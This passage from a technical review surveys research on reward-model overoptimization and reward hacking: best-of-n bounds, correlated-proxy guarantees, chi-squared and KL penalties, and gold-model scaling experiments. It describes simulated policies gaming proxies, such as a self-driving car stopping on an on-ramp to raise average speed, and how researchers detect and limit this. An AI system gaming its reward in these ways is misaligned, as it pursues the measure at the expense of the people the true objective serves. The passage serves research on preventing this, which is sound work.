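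Win rate, like held-out accuracy, doesn't measure how bad a bad answer is. Sriraman and Block prove that if true quality has no upper limit, the loss in average quality can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error is tiny. A small mean squared error doesn't guarantee a small pairwise error either, because slight errors can reverse the order of nearly equal answers. Win rate seems a reasonable goal for a chatbot's style, but a poor one where rare, serious failures matter most.

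In both analyses, best-of-n does harm when n is too large. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block draw n answers, keep the fraction 1/M with the highest scores and return one of those at random. No answer then becomes more than M times as likely, however large n is. In the running example with M = 20, this returns a worthless answer 2% of the time and gives an average quality of about 0.96, even with 10,000 draws. Like the chi-squared method, it replaces the problem of choosing n with that of choosing another number, in this case M.

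### Which of these quantities can a validation set supply?

A validation set from the base policy can be used to estimate the error. Numerical labels give an estimate of ε², and comparisons give an estimate of e. These estimates are averages over prompts, but both analyses concern a single prompt, and the proxy may be much worse on some prompts than on others. A small sample can also miss errors. Developers who checked 1,000 answers and found no errors might set β to zero, which would make the pessimistic method choose only the highest-scoring outputs. They would do better to use the 95% upper limit on the error rate, 0.3%. In the running example, this gives a β of 0.0055 and reduces quality by almost nothing.

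Coverage, which Hsu and colleagues call an oracle constant, is harder to estimate from a validation set because it depends on which answers are truly good. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the coverage C is one divided by the base policy's success rate on the prompt, so developers can estimate it by labelling many answers to the same prompt. Labelling one answer to each of many prompts isn't enough, because that gives only the average success rate. If a base policy succeeds 40% of the time on half of the prompts and 0.4% of the time on the rest, its average success rate is about 20%, which would give a C of about 5, but the actual values are 2.5 for the first half and 250 for the second.

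For open-ended tasks, developers could choose the comparator themselves. If they chose the base policy's best 1% of answers, C would be 100 by definition, but they would still need enough labels on each prompt to know how good those answers are. They could not use a comparator that returns the best answer in a million, because a validation set would almost never include such an answer.

Even exact values of C and ε² don't determine the right n. If we ignore the unknown constants, the formula in Huang and colleagues' theorem gives n ≈ 490 for the running example with C = 100. The quality of best-of-490 averages 0.61 there, compared with 0.94 for best-of-31. With the proxy that has the same mean squared error but underrates perfect answers, quality keeps rising as n grows. The right n depends on whether the proxy's highest scores include errors, so developers have to check the true quality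 of answers selected with the n they plan to use.

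## Does a strong correlation with the true objective protect a proxy in reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n chooses among finished answers, but in most reinforcement learning a system takes a long series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Suppose some cars merging onto a highway drive themselves, and their developers want everyone's commute to be short. The developers train the cars to maximize the average speed of all traffic, because when people drive, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) simulated this in *Correlated Proxies* and found that a trained car stops on the on-ramp and stays there. Because nobody merges, highway traffic moves fast and raises the average speed, but the drivers stuck behind the stopped car never finish their commutes.

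Average speed was a reasonable proxy for how people drive, and Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this idea. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that the base policy visits. (A state is the situation the system is in, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars.) Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

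Reward hacking in this sense is easier to avoid than overoptimization. In the running example, quality starts to fall after n = 31, but best-of-n counts as reward hacking only once quality drops below the base policy's average, at about n = 690.

### Occupancy measures

A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it visits over time. To draw from it, one could run the policy, stop at a random step, and record the current state and action. Researchers usually give later steps less weight by using a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

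μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t).

A policy's average reward is then the average of the reward over its occupancy measure, so density ratios and divergences apply as before, with the base policy's occupancy measure as the source distribution and the new policy's as the target. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer, so the occupancy measure is the distribution of outputs.

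*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimizing a correlated proxy can help at first and then do harm. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Training moves the policy's occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a face. It then has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

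For example, suppose a cleaning robot divides its time equally among idling, cleaning and hiding dirt under the rug. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 1.2, so the two have a correlation of 0.36. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to take time from idling and give some to each of the other activities, so cleaning rises from 33% of the robot's time to 45%. Once the robot has stopped idling, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing cleaning with hiding dirt, and cleaning falls to zero.

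Karwowski and colleagues saw this kind of rise and fall in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments and randomly drawn rewards. The figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems.

### The guarantee

The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a minimum for the new policy's true reward:

true gain / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ_P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

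Both gains are relative to the base policy. σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The guarantee starts with how much the proxy improved, in standard deviations, and subtracts a penalty that is larger when the correlation is weaker or the policy has moved further from the base policy.

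As in the proof of the chi-squared bound on a proxy's error, the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, here applied to the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. When both rewards are measured in standard deviations, that part has a variance of 1 − r².

Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. Despite the division by r, this multiplier of √χ² shrinks as the correlation weakens, from 0.90 at the running example's correlation of 0.994 to 0.27 at a correlation of 0.5.

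Adding the same amount to every score can change a reward model's mean squared error but not its correlation with the true reward. A low mean squared error still implies a high correlation. If the error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε.

In the running example, one standard deviation of true quality is about 0.29. This table gives all values in standard deviations, with the usual upper bound on best-of-n's chi-squared divergence.

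| n | Proxy gain | Penalty | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 2.44 | −0.72 | −0.46 |

Between n = 100 and n = 1,000, the proxy hardly improves but the penalty triples. The guaranteed gain reaches zero at about n = 500, as it did with the earlier chi-squared bound.

A correlation of 0.994 is much higher than most developers could hope for. If proxy scores are spread evenly, the guaranteed gain reaches zero at about n = 299 for a correlation of 0.99, n = 29 for 0.9 and n = 5 for 0.5.

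### Correlation that the policy can't use

A high correlation can come entirely from things the policy doesn't control. Suppose 95% of the variance in answer quality comes from how easy the prompt is, and 5% from the answer itself. A proxy that measures the prompt's effect correctly but reverses the answer's effect has a correlation of 0.9 with true quality. Best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, so with this proxy it always returns the worst one. To catch this, developers would need to label several answers to each prompt and calculate the correlation within prompts.

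Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a common safeguard gives no general guarantee. Developers usually train language models with this safeguard, which penalizes differences between the new and old policies' action probabilities in each state. But in tasks with many steps, policies that choose nearly the same actions can reach very different states.

Suppose a system starts in a good state, and at each step the base policy has a one-in-1,000 chance of moving it permanently to a bad one. A new policy doubles this to two in 1,000. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only about 0.0004 per step, but after 1,000 steps the chance of still being in the good state is 14% under the new policy, compared with 37% under the base policy.

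In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. One trained policy tended to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

The theorem covers penalties based on the average difference in actions per step. For any correlation below 1 and any fixed rule for turning that average into a penalty, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalized proxy score but lowers the true reward. The harm in the proof can be small, though, because the policy controls only a small part of what happens. At a correlation of 0.9, the true reward falls by less than 0.02 standard deviations.

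For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing occupancy measures. With the KL penalty, the two are also equivalent if each word counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Why the type of divergence matters

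A penalty on the KL divergence between occupancy measures may not be enough, because KL divergence rises much less than chi-squared divergence when a policy makes very rare states more common.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this difference can be decisive when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy could raise the chance of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 1,000. Its average score would rise by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000. If it instead raised the chance of scores above a million to one in a million, its average would rise by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.00003 and a chi-squared divergence of about a million.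 When such scores are errors, the policy can get a very high proxy reward under a strict KL penalty without improving true quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. The scores mostly appeared light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also prove that a KL penalty works well if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but they think real errors probably aren't independent. Their result therefore seems more useful as a warning about future reward signals than as an explanation of current failures.

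### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control, a chatbot and a small gridworld. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. For the chatbot, a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one stands in for the true reward.

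Occupancy measures cannot be calculated directly in complex environments, so occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO) trains a classifier to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. It uses the classifier's output to estimate the density ratio, then uses that estimate to reduce the reward for visiting unusual states.

The table shows median true reward over five runs. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

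| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

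Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five environments, even though each proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Policies trained with the chi-squared occupancy penalty outperformed the base policy in every environment. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the KL penalty on actions prevented the worst outcomes but led to little or no improvement.

The evidence for penalizing occupancy is stronger than the evidence for preferring chi-squared to KL. When Laidlaw and colleagues applied the penalties to states without actions, KL did better than chi-squared in traffic and scored −10.24 in the pandemic environment, the best of any penalty there. For the chatbot, the main advantage of chi-squared was consistency. When another language model compared the trained chatbots with the base policy, the chi-squared versions won between 52% and 54% of comparisons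 in every run, while one of the KL versions won only 12%.

These results are also optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, which developers normally can't do. The choice matters a lot. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a score of about −54, far below the base policy's −2.28.

In theory, the strength should be σ_P·√(1 − r²), so developers who don't know r could cautiously use σ_P, the formula's maximum. In glucose control, this gave −113, well below the base policy's −72.6. Exact optimization couldn't have made the policy worse than the base policy, because keeping the base policy guarantees a gain of zero and the best policy must do at least as well. The loss presumably came from imperfect training or poor estimates of the density ratios.

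### The worst true reward with a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy. They train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They can calculate this worst reward with a formula, so they don't need to search for it. If p is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst possible true gain, also in standard deviations, is

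r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²).

The first term comes from the part of the true reward that follows the proxy, and the second comes from the rest, which in the worst case is low wherever the new policy goes more often. Subtracting p² removes the part of the policy's movement that follows the proxy's scores.

In the running example, the new formula raises the guaranteed gain at n = 10 from 1.20 to 1.24 but barely changes it at n = 100 or n = 1,000. The old and new formulas both reach zero when p² = (1 − r²)·χ². Because the new formula gives the exact worst case, no analysis using only these quantities could guarantee an improvement beyond that point. Some true reward with the same correlation would make the new policy worse than the base policy, though that reward might be unrealistic.

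In this condition, the ratio p/√χ² is the correlation, under the base policy, between an output's proxy score and its density ratio, which is how many times more likely the optimized policy is to produce that output than the base policy. An improvement is guaranteed only if the squares of this correlation and of r add up to more than 1. In the running example, the correlation with the density ratio falls from 0.69 at n = 10 to 0.24 at n = 100 and 0.08 at n = 1,000, because best-of-n increasingly favours a tiny group of top-scoring answers and treats nearly all the others alike. Selection can therefore lower quality even when the proxy correlates strongly with quality and selection correlates strongly with the proxy.

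Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in the same five environments. Worst cases are in standard deviations, and true rewards for glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy, true | ORPO, true | Max-min, true | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
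| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The max-min method had a better worst case in every environment, but ORPO earned more true reward in three of the five. The base policy's worst case is exactly zero and every trained policy's is negative, so training made the guarantee worse each time, and none of the trained policies is guaranteed to improve on the base policy. The max-min policies did earn more true reward than the base policy in all five environments, but no one could have known that in advance from the correlation alone.

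A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This assumption rules out many implausible rewards, and the resulting policies' worst-case results were positive in the traffic and pandemic environments. But both became negative when the true reward included a feature missing from the proxy.

### What developers would need to know

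Liu and colleagues chose r without using the true reward. They tried nine values in most environments and kept the one with the best worst case. In the traffic environment, only two of the nine led to a policy better than the base policy. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could instead estimate r by labelling a sample of the base policy's states and actions, with a confidence interval to allow for sampling error.

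If a sample of 1,000 answers from the running example contained none of the rare errors, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1 and the penalty would be zero however far the policy moved. Using the 95% upper limit on the error rate would lower the correlation to 0.982. The guaranteed gain at n = 100 would fall from 0.94 to about 0.38, and it would reach zero at about n = 170 instead of n = 500.

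The labels also have to be numerical values of the true reward, not just comparisons. Both the correlation and σ_R depend on how the true reward varies under the base policy, so a disaster that the base policy never causes has no effect on either.

The guarantee doesn't apply if the new policy visits any state or action that the base policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain rewards there. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's traffic policy spent about 0.04% of its time there, partly because its classifier hadn't been trained long enough to recognize these states and actions. Training the classifier longer roughly halved this share, and the max-min policy made no such visits in the trajectories they sampled. Liu and colleagues left these visits out of the worst-case figures because the reward there could be arbitrarily low.

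Even with exact knowledge and full support, the guarantee may be too conservative to allow any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves on the base policy in both proxy and true reward, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. They also construct environments where maximizing the guaranteed gain leads to the best possible policy. The correlation is the same in both cases, so developers have to calculate the bound for a particular policy to find out whether it guarantees any gain.

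## What do experiments with learned reward models and evaluators show?

A guarantee has to cover the worst errors consistent with what developers know about a proxy, but real reward models may perform much better than this worst case. To find out, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly as they optimize harder, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true objective. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies.

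### The gold-model experiment

The base policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. Gao and colleagues held out 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Optimization changes the distribution of answers but not the gold model's score for a given answer, so the shift is pure covariate shift.

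The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and R the gain in gold score. Two formulas fit the results well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and a larger β means an earlier and lower peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to that level at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The running example declines more steeply than either, with quality peaking at a KL of about 2.5 and returning to the base policy's average by about 5.5.

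Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the gold scores when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. That is good evidence for the formula, although the new data extended only about 30% further in d.

Independent, normally distributed noise alone cannot produce such a fall, so the remaining explanations are another kind of noise and a proxy that fails systematically on unusual answers. One way to distinguish them would be to train a second proxy on fresh comparisons from the base policy and have it score the winning answers. If the second proxy also overrated those answers, the flaw would probably be systematic; otherwise, the first proxy's high scores would have been mostly luck.

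### What made a proxy more robust

Larger proxies were more robust, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while four passes over the same data did not improve it.

Gao and colleagues also guessed that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, even if one was larger and the other had more data. The gold scores at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. The result is encouraging for validation but limited, because all the proxies had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model.

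Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but then reached a higher peak gold score. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given KL, though they warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

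They also estimated the benefit of replacing the reward model as the policy changes. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula gives an extra gain of β·d·log k, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

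### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods skip the reward model and train the policy on labelled pairs, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely relative to the base policy. One might hope this prevents overoptimization, since there is no separate proxy to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three of these algorithms and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat the ones in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell. With loose constraints, most models did best after a quarter of one pass through the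 data.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d fits about as well as the formula, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to a training problem with too few constraints. The loss depends only on the answers in the labelled pairs, so the policy can shift probability to answers outside those pairs. This resembles the failure of an ordinary proxy outside its source distribution, except that here the policy being optimized is also what generalizes badly.

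The largest model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, which trains toward a fixed margin between the two answers in a pair instead of pushing them ever further apart. A larger model with a more restrained objective may therefore avoid most of the problem, at least over one pass through this dataset.

These methods also provide a way to test validation, because the change in an answer's log probability acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often this reward ranked pairs of answers correctly. Among models of the same size, they found no clear relationship between that accuracy and the win rate with any method.

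### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their theoretical model, true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the possible gain over the base policy is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

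where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the current prompt.

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about any others. It can do no better than the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the highest of N normal values is only about √(2·log N) standard deviations above average. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

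To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57.1% for a line in M. Gains therefore clearly slow as data accumulate, but this test could barely distinguish the proposed rule from a plain logarithm. Results for the larger proxies favoured the proposed rule more clearly.

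The trend held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. However, Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Much of the benefit of more data may have come from covering more kinds of prompts.

The theory also gives a better explanation of why quality levels off than of why it falls. Its ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected true value given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers expected quality. Real reward models aren't ideal in this way. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scores to find each peak, so their results show how much a developer could gain by stopping at the right moment, but the developer would still have to find that moment.

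### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

Reward-model benchmarks mostly use answers collected in advance, but a policy in training generates its own. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much this difference matters. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true objective and trained five proxies on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and ranked answers. For some share of the training prompts, they replaced the dataset's answers with answers from the base policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. ArmoRM labelled every pair of answers.

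| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

Of the proxies compared, the one trained only on UltraFeedback's answers was the most accurate on those answers and the least accurate on the policy's. Its advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time, was about two thirds smaller on the policy's answers. A developer who chose among these proxies by their accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers would therefore have picked the worst one for judging this policy.

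This is a fairly clean measurement of covariate shift because the prompts came from the same dataset and the labels came from the same model. The policy's answers were drawn at random, not selected using the proxy's scores, so selection on noise did not affect the result. Optimization could reduce accuracy further.

The policy's answers also seem harder to rank, since even the proxy trained entirely on them reached only 66.0%. The UltraFeedback proxy lost 17.5 points, and training on the policy's answers instead recovered about 7 of them. The rest of the loss may be because two answers from the same small model are closer in quality. Training on an equal mix of the two kinds of answers was a good compromise, gaining 5.3 points on the policy's answers and losing only 0.4 on UltraFeedback's.

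### Why accurate reward models can be poor teachers

When Razin and colleagues trained a policy against proxy reward models, those with high accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers but low accuracy on the policy's own answers tended to cause reward hacking. But accuracy on the policy's own answers wasn't enough to predict success. An artificial reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave all answers similar scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did.

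Reinforcement learning depends on differences between the reward model's scores. If nearly all the answers a policy is likely to give score between 0.50 and 0.51, the training signal is very weak, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time that is proportional to the variance of these scores raised to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the bound.

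After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and at −0.51 with its accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including an artificial one that helps make the accuracy correlation negative. Still, a benchmark can fail to predict training results even without covariate shift, because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

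Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors in a proxy reward can help training. Suppose a policy often gives mediocre answers and rarely gives excellent ones. Rewarding the mediocre answers accurately can make them so common that the policy takes arbitrarily long to discover the excellent ones. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answers low scores avoids this delay.

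Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on rare enough answers have almost no effect on reinforcement learning for a limited time, because an answer's influence on each update is proportional to its probability. This is consistent with the running example, where reinforcement learning could raise a one-in-1,000 error to near certainty, because the example describes the policy that training would eventually reach and the proof concerns how long it takes to get there. As training gets longer, the errors have to be exponentially rarer for the guarantee to hold. This may be one reason why imperfect reward models often work well in short training runs.

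Shang and colleagues used their theory to design accuracy measures that give less weight to harmless errors. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Do benchmark scores predict results?

Whether validation carries over to new tasks depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three incorrect ones. They then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on these tests. This is strong evidence that validation can carry over to new tasks under mild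 selection. However, picking the best of 16 makes any given answer at most 16 times as likely, so rare errors have little chance to affect the results.

The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with 17 of the reward models. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. These reward models raised the policy's average score on nine tests from 54.1 to about 60, roughly what DPO achieved with the same preference data.

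Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse when used to train policies with reinforcement learning. These reward models had either started from a different model than the policy or been trained on different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. They reported the best checkpoint from each policy's training, so any later decline would not appear in their results.

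The earlier *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies, possibly because developers had started tuning their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect something similar, because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed more for their own models than for other developers' models. If so, this is another case of reusing one validation set, since the whole field was choosing proxies using the same examples.

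Other benchmarks may predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-n and reinforcement learning results than other benchmarks' scores do. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations predict results better than averages do, which makes sense if optimization tends to find a proxy's weak points.

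In at least one recent experiment, the more accurate judge also trained the better policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that check science answers against a list of criteria. One was a simple classifier that used the internal activity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. On held-out answers, the small judge scored 0.835 on a standard accuracy measure, and the large one scored 0.609.

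Used as a reward model, the small judge raised a policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643, while the large judge raised it to 0.594 and took more than ten times as much computing time. Xie and colleagues also report that the small judge's signal carried over to other tasks and subjects. Accuracy may not be the only reason training with the small judge worked better. It gave each criterion a probability instead of a yes or no, and Razin and colleagues' results suggest that finer differences between scores can speed up training.

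### A case where the more accurate judge trained a worse policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that judge creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to label the better story in each pair. The model's choices matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then trained proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the gold model's judgments.

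Half of the proxy judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and the others gave only the verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies. A policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the policy learned from the choice.

In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model than the policy trained with a reasoning judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which normally means winning about 67% of pairwise comparisons. In five of the eight cases, the 95% interval for the lead excluded zero. After their peaks, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points, and those trained with verdict-only judges lost 60.

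Accuracy was also a misleading way to compare checkpoints of the same judge. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier checkpoint trained the better policy. The usual practice of keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score would therefore have selected the worse judge for training a policy.

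Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judges with different methods, so either the reasoning or the training method could have made the reasoning judges worse.

Some proxies in this study also remained effective under strong optimization. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, results kept improving as the verdict-only judges grew to 14 billion parameters. Several of the best policies were still at or near their peak when the main measurements ended, after about 460 steps. In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, loosening the constraint that kept the policy near its starting point raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. This much optimization had not yet exposed any serious flaw in that judge that the gold model could detect.

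### The gold model is also a proxy

The gold model in this experiment was a verdict-only judge from the same Qwen3 family as the proxies, so its ratings might be biased towards policies trained with similar judges. Raychev and colleagues checked this with a different model, which compared the best outputs from the two kinds of training on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It chose the verdict-only policies' outputs in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 42% to 63%). The gold ratings in those two settings would normally imply win rates of about 69% and 82%. The second model is also from the Qwen family and the sample is small, but the advantage of verdict-only training seems to depend a lot on which model is judging.

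The gold model also failed to detect repetition that readers would probably notice. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others open the same way. The true objective here depends on the whole collection, so no score for a single story or pair can fully capture it.

The gold model's 79% validation figure came from stories written by people, but Raychev and colleagues then used the model to rate stories written by increasingly optimized policies. They acknowledge that agreement on the old stories doesn't establish that the model's preferences are reliable on the new ones. Other proxies have the same weakness, including any language-model judge that developers validate on one generation of models and then use to evaluate the next. Checking whether a proxy is still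 reliable would require collecting human verdicts on the newer outputs.

A gold model is still useful for studying how proxies fail, because it scores every output consistently and cheaply. Gao and colleagues could never have paid people to judge enough answers to fit their curves. But such an experiment detects only the errors that the proxy doesn't share with the gold model. If both reward confident nonsense, the gold score will keep rising while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so the fall in quality they measured could easily be smaller than the one users would experience.

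## Can old data be reweighted, or error bars widened, to fit the new outputs?

Human verdicts on new outputs are slow and expensive to collect, but developers usually have thousands of verdicts on old ones. Under covariate shift, the old verdicts are still correct, but the old examples come in the wrong proportions. Statisticians have two main ways to deal with this. They can count some old examples more heavily, so that the old data resemble the new outputs, or they can keep the proxy's scores unchanged and give each one an error bar that is wider for outputs the old data hardly cover.

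### Importance weighting

Importance weighting counts each old example in proportion to its density ratio. Suppose developers have labelled 1,000 old answers, 900 short and 100 long. The evaluator that misjudges 5% of short answers and 40% of long ones gets 45 short answers and 40 long ones wrong, an error rate of 8.5%. If half of the new answers are long, each short answer gets a weight of 0.56 and each long one a weight of 5. The weighted errors then total 25 + 200 = 225 out of 1,000, so developers can calculate that the evaluator's error rate on the new answers is 22.5% without labelling any of them.

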